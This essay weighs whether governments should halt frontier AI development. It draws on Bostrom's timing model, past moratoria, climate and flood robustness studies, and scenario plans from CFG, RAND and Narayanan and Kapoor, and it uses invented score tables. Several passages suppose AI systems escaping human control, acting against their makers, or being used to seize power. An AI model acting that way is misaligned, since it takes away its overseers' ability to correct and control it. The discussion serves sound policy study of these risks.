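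In terms of the earlier example, measures that reduce r (the chance that a rival builds during the wait) tend to increase q (the chance that the wait never ends). A company's voluntary pause has a very low q but lasts only a few months. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

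### How past moratoria ended

Some moratoria have ended quickly, and at least one became entrenched. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

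In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause proved temporary, and the government ended it in December 2017 after adopting a procedure for reviewing such proposals.

The moratorium on commercial whaling, by contrast, has been hard to lift, though it has not stopped all commercial whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, and undertook to consider new limits by 1990. The zero limits are still in force. Changing them requires a three-quarters majority, which supporters of whaling have never had. Norway, which had formally objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission and resumed in 2019.

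The difference probably comes from who had to act to end each halt. The biologists had imposed their own pause and wanted to get back to work, and the US government could restore its funding without asking other countries. The whaling states needed the votes of governments that had no interest in whaling. The withdrawal clause of an AI treaty would matter for the same reason. However, many supporters of the whaling moratorium wanted it to last, so its persistence is not clear evidence of a trap.

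These cases can't give a value for q because they are too few and none involved an industry with anything like the money or military importance of AI. Those stakes would create strong pressure to end an AI halt early, which lowers the chance that it becomes permanent and raises the chance that someone breaks it. Still, the whaling case suggests that a promise to review a halt is weak protection if lifting it takes a large majority. A halt that lapses unless governments renew it would put the burden on those who want it to continue.

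### The cost of delay

Even a halt that ends on time does irreversible harm, because some people will die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to measure this harm. About 62 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and calculates how much risk a patient should accept.

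The simplest version asks whether to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

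Prizes of this size weaken the case for waiting even when learning is just as valuable. Suppose the good case in the earlier example brings 500 instead of 50. The expected result is then 370 from building now and 400 from waiting. The quasi-option value is still 40, but waiting is better only if the chance of a permanent halt is below 7.5%, compared with 75% before. Minimax regret also switches from waiting to building, because the largest regret from waiting rises to 510 while that from building now stays at 190.

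Governments can also delay a launch instead of ruling it out. In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year) and r is now the rate at which the risk shrinks. At that point, another year's wait would cost as much expected life through ordinary deaths as it would save through safety. The formula gives these results:

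| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 69% or lower | None | None | 14 years |
| **10%** | 19% or lower | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| **50%** | 3% or lower | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research progresses slowly, waiting is less worthwhile, so launching is the better choice in the model despite enormous risks. A reader may reasonably take this as a reason to doubt the model's values rather than to launch.

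Bostrom then finds that discounting the future lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better quality of life usually shortens it. In a more realistic version of the model, safety research progresses fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of superhuman work, because they can test the system itself. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause there for months or a few years. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises this advice in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, writing that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky.

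In a further version, the system can pass or fail safety tests. Developers then do better to launch soon if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing than to commit to a fixed launch date. The value of being able to respond to the results is again quasi-option value, and it is lost if competition or politics prevents developers from acting on a failed test. Waiting with a trigger is meant to secure that freedom in advance.

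The replies have focused on whose interests Bostrom counts in the paper, which considers only people alive today. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, discussing the paper in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one exchange concerned people's wishes for their children to live happily and for the world not to end. The person replying agreed that people have these wishes, but added that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier launch.

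Bostrom does not claim that the narrow view is the right one. In a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that judging the best timing overall would mean including other important factors. His 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. In the 2026 paper, he also accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is.

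Counting future generations makes the best wait much longer. Suppose the only aim is that humanity survives, that dangers other than AI carry an invented extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and that safety research reduces the AI risk by 10% a year. It is then best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%, instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is 29 years instead of 8 months. Binder (2021) weighs the same two kinds of danger in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

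The difference between 8 months and 29 years comes from what people value, so more evidence will not settle it. A robustness analysis of a halt therefore has to score the outcomes under both sets of values. A two-year suspension would be longer than is optimal in Bostrom's model in this case and much shorter than is optimal in the survival model.

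## Drastic recommendations from robustness analyses of climate and infrastructure

Some robustness analyses of climate policy and infrastructure have recommended drastic action, so the method is not limited to mild measures. However, one flood plan postponed its largest decision, and many studies included no drastic option.

### Immediate cuts in emissions

Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action*, ran an improved version of DICE, a model of the world economy and climate built by the economist William Nordhaus. DICE traces how production causes emissions, how emissions warm the planet and how warming damages production. A policy in the model is an abatement path, the share of emissions the world avoids each year.

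The researchers combined different abatement paths with different assumptions, including those about population, economic growth, technology and climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles). This produced 5.2 million scenarios, according to *Achieving Tolerable Climate*, Future Hindsight's notes to a podcast interview with Lamontagne. Truthdig's *New Study Calls for ‘Immediate Action’ on Climate Crisis* reported that a tolerable future had to keep warming in 2100 to 2°C or less above historic levels. The economic results also had to be tolerable.

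Tufts University's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019), a press release from Lamontagne's university, describes the 2°C target as exceptionally difficult to meet in all but the most optimistic climate scenarios. Future Hindsight reports that the world had to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 for at least an even chance of a tolerable future. That was a drastic move for an economy that still got about four-fifths of its energy from fossil fuels and had 11 years to change.

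Success depended mainly on how quickly the world cut emissions and how sensitive the climate was, and governments control only the first. If sensitivity is high, the chance of a tolerable future may already be gone in some scenarios, according to Tufts University. But slow abatement almost always failed, across a very wide range of sensitivities. The researchers called even rapid abatement a gamble, in part because it relied on technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but they still judged it the safest course. Rapid abatement fails less often than the other options, but it still fails in many scenarios, so it is not robust in the strict sense.

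Lamontagne said that "uncertainty can be a solid reason to take immediate action," the opposite of the lesson critics of robustness analysis would expect. Lamontagne and colleagues accept that aggressive abatement will be very costly and do little about warming in the near term, because most of the benefit goes to later generations.

The result depends on the 2°C limit, a standard the researchers chose and that mild policies could rarely meet. Slower paths would have passed with a limit of 3°C, and when Nordhaus used DICE to find the policy with the best balance of costs and benefits, that policy allowed about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. But this dependence doesn't support the charge of timidity, because it shows that a robustness test can be as demanding as the people setting its threshold want it to be.

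*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares decision rules more directly. It also favours faster cuts, reporting that aiming to avoid regret leads to more aggressive reductions than aiming for the best expected outcome. This is because weak policy causes far more regret if growth takes an unfavourable course or climate damage proves severe than strong policy does if the danger turns out to be small.

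Robustness tests can also reject the more drastic of two options. In tests with GCAM, a detailed model of energy technologies, limiting carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million brought net benefits across a broad range of futures. A limit of 450 did so only if damage was worse than usually assumed, several technologies made breakthroughs, or analysts gave more weight to the distant future. The looser limit still requires large emissions cuts.

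### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) studies a simpler problem, in which a town benefits from activities that pollute a lake. If the pollution passes an unknown level, the lake abruptly fills with algae and may never recover.

Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected utility, the precautionary principle and several robust approaches. One robust approach gave up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, another looked for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and a third tried to keep options open. All three led to similar strategies, even though critics particularly distrust the rule of keeping options open and the other two rules judge results. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough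 and there are enough options to choose from.

A hypothetical version of the problem shows when the robust choice is a ban rather than a compromise. Suppose the town can discharge 0, 40 or 80 tonnes a year, each tonne is worth 1, and a collapse costs 200.

| Invented scores | Lake collapses above 100 tonnes | Lake collapses above 50 tonnes | Lake collapses above 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No discharge** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
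| **40 tonnes** | 40 | 40 | −160 |
| **80 tonnes** | 80 | −120 | −120 |

If the threshold must be either 100 or 50 tonnes, the largest regret is 80 for a complete ban, 40 for the compromise of discharging 40 tonnes, and 160 for discharging 80 tonnes. The compromise is therefore the best option under minimax regret. If the threshold might also be 10 tonnes, the largest regret from the compromise rises to 160, and a complete ban becomes the best option. Maximin gives the same two answers. The compromise is robust only while the town can be confident that 40 tonnes is below the threshold.

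A different definition of robustness would make the ban harder to justify. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define it as trading a small decrease in expected performance for a significant improvement in the worst cases. If the town thinks thresholds of 100, 50 and 10 tonnes have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, discharging 80 tonnes has an expected score of 60. A ban gives up all 60, which is not a small decrease. This definition limits how much a drastic move may reduce expected performance, regardless of what the move prevents.

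### Louisiana's coast

Since the 1930s, Louisiana has lost nearly 2,000 square miles of coastal land. In 2012 the state adopted a 50-year, $50 billion plan of 109 projects to rebuild marshes and protect towns from floods. RAND analysts had built a tool that helped officials compare hundreds of possible projects under different assumptions about sea-level rise, sinking land and other uncertainties.

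Much of the plan is hard to undo. Louisiana cannot recover money it has spent on floodwalls or on pumping sediment into marshes, and people who build houses behind a new levee will expect the state to maintain it. The plan as a whole is more flexible. The state revises it every few years and pays for it in stages, so officials can drop or replace projects that have not started.

Louisiana has even cancelled a project that was already under construction. The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, which would have cost about $3 billion, was meant to carry mud from the Mississippi River into disappearing wetlands. Work began in 2023, but costs rose, and people in the fishing industry objected that the fresh water would ruin oyster beds and drive away shrimp. The state cancelled the project in July 2025, after spending more than $500 million. Because the plan could be adjusted, a later government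 was able to abandon one of its boldest parts.

Louisiana's plan shows that analysts can use robustness methods to support very large commitments. It is weaker evidence that the methods led to such a large one, because officials set the budget largely by judging how much money they could raise. The analysis helped them choose which projects to fund.

### Nuclear power in Britain

Expanding nuclear power in Britain would be another very large commitment, but here the scenarios differ widely in how much they include. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) examines many possible low-carbon energy systems for Britain and Germany. Britain's nuclear plants produce up to about 400 terawatt-hours a year in one group of scenarios, more than the country now generates from all sources, while in another group it builds few new plants or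 none. The result depends heavily on construction costs, financing and competition from other technologies.

In business strategy terms, a large nuclear programme is therefore a big bet. The UK government has made part of this bet by committing £14.2 billion to Sizewell C, a large plant in Suffolk, and more than £2.5 billion to small reactors at Wylfa in Wales. Together with Hinkley Point C, already under construction, these should add almost 8 gigawatts of capacity in the 2030s.

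Once the plants are running, neither the construction spending nor the radioactive waste can be undone. The size of the later programme can still be changed. The government intends the first three reactors at Wylfa to lead to a longer series, but later governments could stop at three if costs stay high.

State support also complicates the test, because cheaper finance makes nuclear power more competitive. A government that provides it helps to bring about the scenarios in which the plants are worth building. An analyst will overstate the risk of building them by treating financing as outside the government's control, and will understate it by counting the lower interest rate but ignoring the risk passed to taxpayers.

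A result that hardly varies between scenarios may reflect only what the modellers held fixed, and it is not a recommendation. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* calls Germany's exit from coal "highly robust" because nearly all its scenarios include one, but those scenarios reflect a German law that requires the exit by 2038.

### When waiting was the robust choice

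London's flood planners reached a milder conclusion. The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s. In the 2000s the Environment Agency examined whether rising seas would require replacing the barrier. It tested its options against a range of possible sea-level rises, up to an extreme case of 2.7 metres by 2100.

The government approved the resulting plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. The agency would maintain and raise the existing defences, and wait until around 2050 to choose a long-term solution, such as a new barrier, in time for it to be working by 2070. A new barrier would cost billions of pounds and be almost impossible to move, so the plan left its design, location and timing open. The plan also protected riverside land that later defences might need.

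The delay made sense here because the existing defences had spare capacity and the sea rises slowly enough for tide gauges to show the trend decades in advance. The planners also knew roughly how much warning they needed, since the barrier had begun working about 30 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. The agency kept checking its assumptions, and in 2023 it brought the decision forward to 2040. It also moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050.

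Climate policy can use observations in a similar way. Marangoni and colleagues (2021) modelled abatement strategies that respond to measured warming, and found that these strategies hedge against extreme climate futures. But most of the warming from today's emissions will outlast any later change of policy, so an observation may come too late to prevent that warming even if it leaves time to build a barrier.

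### Evidence of a bias towards small steps

The best evidence for the charge is a review of how analysts have used these methods. *Decision making for transformative change* (Few, Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2023) examined 44 case studies of real infrastructure decisions. Of these, 34 concerned water and 12 transport, and half used RDM.

The reviewers examined whether the studies considered actions that could transform a system. They used a scale devised by the systems scientist Donella Meadows, which runs from shallow changes, such as a new price or a larger reservoir, through changes in rules and information, to deep changes in goals and beliefs. About three-quarters of the studies considered only shallow actions. When a study included a deeper action, its model could not show that action transforming the system. Three water studies, for example, included public education but represented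 it as a percentage cut in demand.

Few and colleagues also found that none of the 44 studies explicitly compared different accounts of how the system works, although the field's definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about this. Twenty-one varied some assumption about the system's structure, but most did so by changing numbers within a single model. Analysts usually settle on a model early, and replacing it later is difficult and expensive. If that model describes the system as it is now, analyses based on it will tend to favour actions that leave the system much as it is.

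These findings support the charge less than they appear to, because a shallow action can still be drastic. Louisiana's plan would count as shallow, since it mostly builds walls and moves earth, while a school lesson about saving water would count as deep. Many of the studies also set out to protect an existing system from floods or drought, so their clients had not asked for a transformation. Few and colleagues say it is unclear whether the omissions come from the methods or from the decisions analysts applied them to.

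People who have used the methods give a more direct warning. Few and colleagues report that Bloemen and colleagues, writing in 2019 about Dutch flood planning, recognised that plans tend to start with small protective measures and leave system-changing ones for the long term. Each small measure adds to the money invested in the old approach, which makes it harder to switch. For instance, a town that raises its levee every 20 years has more to lose by relocating after each raise. The editors of the field's main handbook list preparing the switch to system-changing measures as one of the field's two most prominent challenges.

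Robustness analysis can also weaken a drastic plan without proposing another. *A robust decision-making approach in climate policy design* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2024) applied RDM to Britain's Sixth Carbon Budget, which requires emissions in 2035 to be 78% below their 1990 level, to show how fragile the conventional modelling behind national climate policy is. A government could respond by strengthening its measures, but one that already wanted to weaken them could use that fragility as an excuse.

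Robustness analysis can recommend drastic measures, as its use in climate and infrastructure shows. Its bias toward mild measures comes from starting with the existing system and repairing it.

### What carries over to AI

The lake problem is the easiest to apply to AI because its logic doesn't depend on a detailed model. If experts agreed that some level of AI capability was safe in every credible scenario, a cap at that level would be like the discharge of 40 tonnes, and a complete halt would be unnecessary. If they cannot agree that any level beyond today's is safe, the case for a halt is stronger. But the town can stop polluting without creating a new danger, whereas a halt on AI could fail because a rival evades it, or could last longer than needed. A halt would therefore not have the safe row of zeros that "no discharge" has.

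The case for waiting in London applies less well to AI, because waiting for a warning is robust only if the warning will arrive early enough to act on. AI capabilities can change within months, tests may miss a dangerous ability, and governments can take years to negotiate a treaty. Nobody knows how much spare protection the existing safeguards provide.

The largest difference from AI is how well the models can be tested. Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, and flood engineers can check theirs against past storms, though economists still argue about the damage estimates in DICE. AI strategists have no comparable record of systems more capable than people escaping control or staying within it. Running an untested model five million times would explore its assumptions thoroughly without showing whether they were true.

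Such a model could still show which assumptions change the decision, as the lake example does, and comparing several rival models would be better than relying on one. Lempert describes comparing models this way as a central part of the field, although the infrastructure studies rarely did it. For AI, it would require at least two models, one in which extra time makes the control problem easier to solve and one in which it does not.

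Models like DICE also tend to treat the world as a single decision-maker, so they can show what immediate global action would achieve but not how to get rival governments to take it. The Louisiana and London plans didn't face that problem because each had one government in charge. A halt agreement would face it, and may suffer more from defection than climate policy does. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country doesn't emit reduces warming a little, even if its neighbours do nothing, but a halt could achieve very little if a single developer outside it was able to build the dangerous system.

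## Why scenario-based plans for AI have recommended mild measures

Research groups that plan for several possible AI futures mostly recommend preparation, such as safety research, technical experts in government and stronger cyber defences. The most detailed of these plans does not recommend a halt to AI development. The analysts may have found that a halt failed the robustness test, left it untested, or set it aside as politically impossible.

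### Five futures and twenty policies

*AI Preparedness* (2026) is a plan from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG wanted policies that would strengthen Europe's position however AI develops, and tested them against five futures. In Plateau, progress slows because training data run short and AI agents stay unreliable. In Big AI, a few companies become so dominant that almost nobody can compete. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for the lead and put safety second. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate safety standards, ways to verify them and perhaps pauses in development. In Takeoff, AI systems automate AI research and improve very quickly.

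CFG began with more than forty policies. Seven of its staff independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each future. They also stated their confidence in each policy and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those that staff were confident in and often picked as favourites.

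These are eight of the twenty, with CFG's judgements:

| Policy | Critical or essential in | Least pressing in | Political tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A single EU capital market, to help AI companies raise money** | Big AI, Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau | Low |
| **Zones with fast permits for AI data centres** | Big AI, Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau | Medium |
| **AI-powered cyber defence** | Big AI, Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau | High |
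| **Basic research on AI safety** | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau | High |
| **Research to make AI models harder to misuse** | Plateau, Arms Race | Big AI | Medium |
| **Technology to verify international AI agreements** | Arms Race, Diplomacy | Plateau | Medium |
| **A "CERN for AI"** | Arms Race, Diplomacy | Plateau | Medium |
| **Tax systems that can survive a fall in wages** | Takeoff | Plateau | Low |

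Some of these policies are large. The "CERN for AI" would be an international research institution, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. It would study safety and look for more trustworthy kinds of AI. CFG insists on a large scale because smaller, scattered efforts have repeatedly failed. Another of the twenty, reducing Europe's dependence on foreign energy, materials and military protection, would probably keep European prices higher than American or Chinese ones.

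CFG rates six policies as very urgent, including the data centre zones and safety research, because delay would make them much less effective or close off later choices.

The twenty policies are still mild in that none would stop companies from building more capable AI, and several would help them build it. CFG's results show that a scenario test can select expensive policies, but not whether it can select a severe restriction.

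### What the test measured and what the filters removed

CFG describes how valuable each of the twenty policies would be in each future, and identifies no future in which any of them would do harm. This approach is close to the no-regret standard and, as in the earlier worked table, does not show how much better a bolder policy might have done.

The choice of futures also made it hard to see the value of a halt. None of CFG's five summaries describes people losing control of AI. In Takeoff, living conditions improve dramatically while people struggle to oversee systems they no longer understand. CFG recommends safety research partly to prevent a loss of control in that future, but a halt would be most valuable in a future where such research failed.

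CFG says it then favoured tractable policies over politically challenging ones, and it warns that important measures facing "prohibitive political barriers" may not appear. It still kept three policies that it rated low on tractability, including the single capital market. But a binding halt would need the agreement of the United States and China as well as European governments.

Two other criteria counted against a halt. CFG wanted policies with identifiable actors and mechanisms, but nobody has yet built a system to enforce a halt. It also wanted policies that reinforce one another, but a halt would remove much of the reason for building new data centres. In describing its method, CFG does not name the policies it dropped, so readers cannot tell whether its staff scored and rejected a halt or never considered one.

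CFG had good reason to consider tractability, because a policy that no government will adopt does no good. But it scored tractability only once, based on present institutions and political appetite, even though its own scenarios imply that tractability will change. A pause that is impossible today might have wide support in the Diplomacy scenario, where a serious incident has already frightened governments. Scoring tractability separately in each scenario could identify measures worth preparing before they become possible.

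CFG acknowledges that it relied on expert judgement rather than quantitative modelling, and that its scores do not capture how the policies affect one another. The second limitation is a particular problem because CFG also warns governments against choosing only some of the policies, since leaving some out could undermine the rest. If five linked policies each had an independent 80% chance of adoption, governments would adopt all five only about a third of the time. The package may therefore be much less robust than the individual policies in it.

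### Moves that change which scenario occurs

Even without the political filter, CFG's staff would have found a halt hard to score. In the Diplomacy scenario, governments are already negotiating and may be considering a pause, so proposing one would add little. In the Arms Race scenario, the United States and China are competing too hard to agree. The main benefit of proposing a halt might be to turn an arms race into diplomacy, but neither scenario's score would include that benefit.

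To see how large this error can be, suppose a government is deciding whether to campaign for an AI treaty. The outcome scores 80 points if rival governments cooperate and 30 if they race. Campaigning lowers the score by 5 points.

| Invented scores | Rivals cooperate | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| **No campaign** | 80 | 30 |
| **Campaign** | 75 | 25 |

The campaign scores lower in both scenarios, but it can still be the better choice if it makes cooperation more likely. If it raises the chance of cooperation from 20% to 50%, for example, the expected score is 50 with the campaign and 40 without it. The table leaves out this benefit because it compares scores within each scenario and doesn't account for the campaign's effect on which scenario occurs.

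Analysts can correct this by defining the scenarios by how rivals would respond:

| Invented scores | Rivals cooperate anyway (20%) | Rivals cooperate only after a campaign (30%) | Rivals race anyway (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No campaign** | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| **Campaign** | 75 | 75 | 25 |

The facts are the same, but the analysis now shows the campaign's benefit. The largest regret is 5 with the campaign and 45 without it, so minimax regret recommends the campaign. Maximin still recommends against it, because the money is wasted in the worst case.

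Whether a future counts as an outside event depends on who is choosing. A small country can reasonably treat an arms race between the United States and China as something it cannot prevent, but the US government cannot, because its own decisions are part of the race. Europe has some influence over both powers but controls neither, so CFG's futures suit a European plan better than an American one. CFG recognises that today's policies will help determine which futures are possible, but a separate score for each future cannot reflect this.

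The same omission can make mild policies look safer than they are. CFG considers secure data centres for defence and intelligence essential in its Arms Race scenario, but if every major power builds them, an arms race may become more likely. Europe might build them to prepare for an arms race it would prefer to avoid, and a rival could respond by building its own.

### Similar advice from RAND

RAND's recent work for American policymakers also favours preparation. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) describe six archetypal strategies and end with several no-regret steps. They offer these steps as the first foundations of a national strategy, which leaves room for larger choices later. A RAND newsletter, *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, lists steps from Mazarr's later work, including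 building AI expertise in government and teaching AI skills across society. These steps would be useful in almost any future, but they would not stop a dangerous training run.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a US strategy for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. The goals are to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to give leaders as many long-term options as possible.

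The strategy shares the goals of a robustness analysis, but Frelinger and Mueller define it as one that does not restrict the pace of AI, so its mildness is not evidence that a restriction would fail a robustness test. They took inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government can withstand a crisis with a rival if its own forces and institutions keep working, but it would find it much harder to withstand a crisis caused by an AI system that nobody could switch off.

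Frightening scenarios do not necessarily produce drastic recommendations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on exercises built around a "robot insurgency". Participants still prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. This probably has to do with the format, since the exercises belong to a series called "Day After Artificial General Intelligence". People responding to a crisis can no longer prevent it by halting development, and can only wish they had prepared better.

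In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) varies the costs of AI risks across four intermediate scenarios and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. Jackson considers a world in which AI accidents are normal, and resilience is most useful when a country can recover from each one. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* also advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, although its title suggests harsher measures.

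Some of this work does include restraint. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, along with assurance and resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Restraint on AI looks extreme compared with business as usual, but much less so compared with a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

### The case for policies that survive a wrong assumption

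The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for mild measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and with people still in control. They accept that they could be wrong, and propose that governments that do not know whom to believe should prefer policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove incorrect.

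The rule responds to a dilemma. If superintelligence is coming, safety may require a few closely watched organisations to control powerful AI. But if AI is a normal technology, the greater dangers may be monopoly and the abuse of power, and spreading AI widely may be the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can resolve this by compromise, because a measure that reduces one danger can make the other worse.

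They also don't think governments can resolve it with probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or rules for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Even the direction of a policy's effects is uncertain, since a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely.

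Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to legitimacy, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They observe that California's AI safety bill united scholars unconvinced by its justifications and companies protecting their interests in opposition. A halt would restrict many more people on the basis of the same disputed beliefs.

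Narayanan and Kapoor also think research may settle part of the dispute. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, in the same category. The true risk may be zero, and research could show whether it is. They therefore want governments to make better evidence a major policy goal, by funding research and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

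Meanwhile, governments can strengthen defences that work against several dangers at once. Better-protected power stations are harder to attack, whether the attacker is a criminal, a criminal using AI or a misaligned AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor list three groups of no-regret policies:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| **A more resilient society** | A free press, fair labour markets |
| **Groundwork for later action** | Risk research, transparency from developers, expertise in government, international cooperation |
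| **Direct protection** | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers |

These arguments make a strong case for the policies. A government can adopt them now without deciding who is right about superintelligence, and both camps have reasons to support them. That support could help the policies outlast a change of government, while a halt that half the electorate considered baseless might not survive the next election. Even a government that later decides on a halt will need the expertise and warning systems.

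The rule is less convincing as a limit on what governments may do. Taken literally, it would forbid insurance, because the premium is a loss if the house never burns down. A sensible reading would allow small losses, but then someone has to decide how large a loss to accept in order to avoid a catastrophe. The rule gives no way to decide this, and it leaves out the harm that a permitted policy fails to prevent.

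Carrying on as now also depends on the assumption that people will be able to control the systems they build. If that is wrong, carrying on could be far more harmful than a halt. The argument from legitimacy has a similar difficulty. A ban limits developers' freedom on the basis of a disputed belief, but if governments do nothing, developers may expose everyone else to a risk that many people reasonably refuse to accept.

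The asteroid comparison is also limited, because waiting for evidence before imposing a halt on AI is riskier than waiting for a better measurement of an orbit. Astronomers knew the date of YR4's possible impact and had seven years to track the asteroid. AI researchers do not know how long they have, and developers keep building stronger systems while the research goes on.

Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond their own rule by recommending a fourth group of policies, including support for competition through open releases of AI models. They accept that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. But an open release can't be reversed, so being ready to change course offers little protection.

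One possible reply is that restricting open models is also harmful if AI turns out to be normal, because it strengthens the largest companies. If so, neither openness nor restriction satisfies the rule. Governments still have to choose between them, so they must compare how bad each mistake would be.

### How adding or removing a scenario changes the answer

In the worked table, the halt beat the no-regret package on both minimax regret and maximin. Adding or removing scenarios can reverse both results, even if every existing score stays the same.

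Suppose an analyst removes "fast progress, control unsolved" as too speculative. That was the scenario in which the halt did most good, so the package now wins on regret, with 7 against the halt's 45. The halt still wins on maximin because it does slightly better than the package when a rival evades the agreement. If the analyst removes that scenario too, the halt scores below the package in both remaining scenarios, and no reasonable test can rank it above the package.

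A critic of the halt might instead add a scenario in which it leads to lasting repression. We can keep this scenario independent of the choice by defining it as one where AI turns out to be controllable and governments that gain emergency powers never give them up. Carrying on and the package each score 85 here, and the halt scores 5. The package now wins on regret, with a maximum of 60 against the halt's 80, and on maximin, with a worst score of 8 against the halt's 5.

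A supporter of the halt can respond with another scenario, in which people can control AI but the first group to build a very powerful system uses it to seize permanent power. If carrying on scores 3 there, the package 4 and the halt 85, the halt narrowly wins both tests again.

| Scenarios in the table | Largest regret, package | Largest regret, halt | Worst score, package | Worst score, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
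| **Original four** | 60 | 45 | 8 | 15 |
| **Without "fast progress, control unsolved"** | 7 | 45 | 8 | 15 |
| **Original four, plus lasting repression** | 60 | 80 | 8 | 5 |
| **Original four, plus repression and a seizure of power** | 81 | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Both tests ignore probability, so a scenario's likelihood can affect the result only through the decision to include it in the table. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as declaring it impossible.

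### Who decides which scenarios count

CFG developed its futures through expert workshops, and its staff judged the policies against them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a sudden takeoff and see no need to look further ahead than the world they describe. Many supporters of a halt would start with the scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out, so each group can run an honest test and find its own policy robust.

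A reasonable way to choose scenarios is to let each party propose them, but require an explanation of how each one could come about that others can examine and that does not contradict the evidence. Admitting only scenarios that most experts find plausible would suppress the disagreement that makes the uncertainty deep, while letting every party add scenarios without limit could let the last person to add one decide the result. The same standard has to apply to everyone. For example, an analyst who rejects a loss of control because it has never happened must also reject a permanent global AI police state for the same reason.

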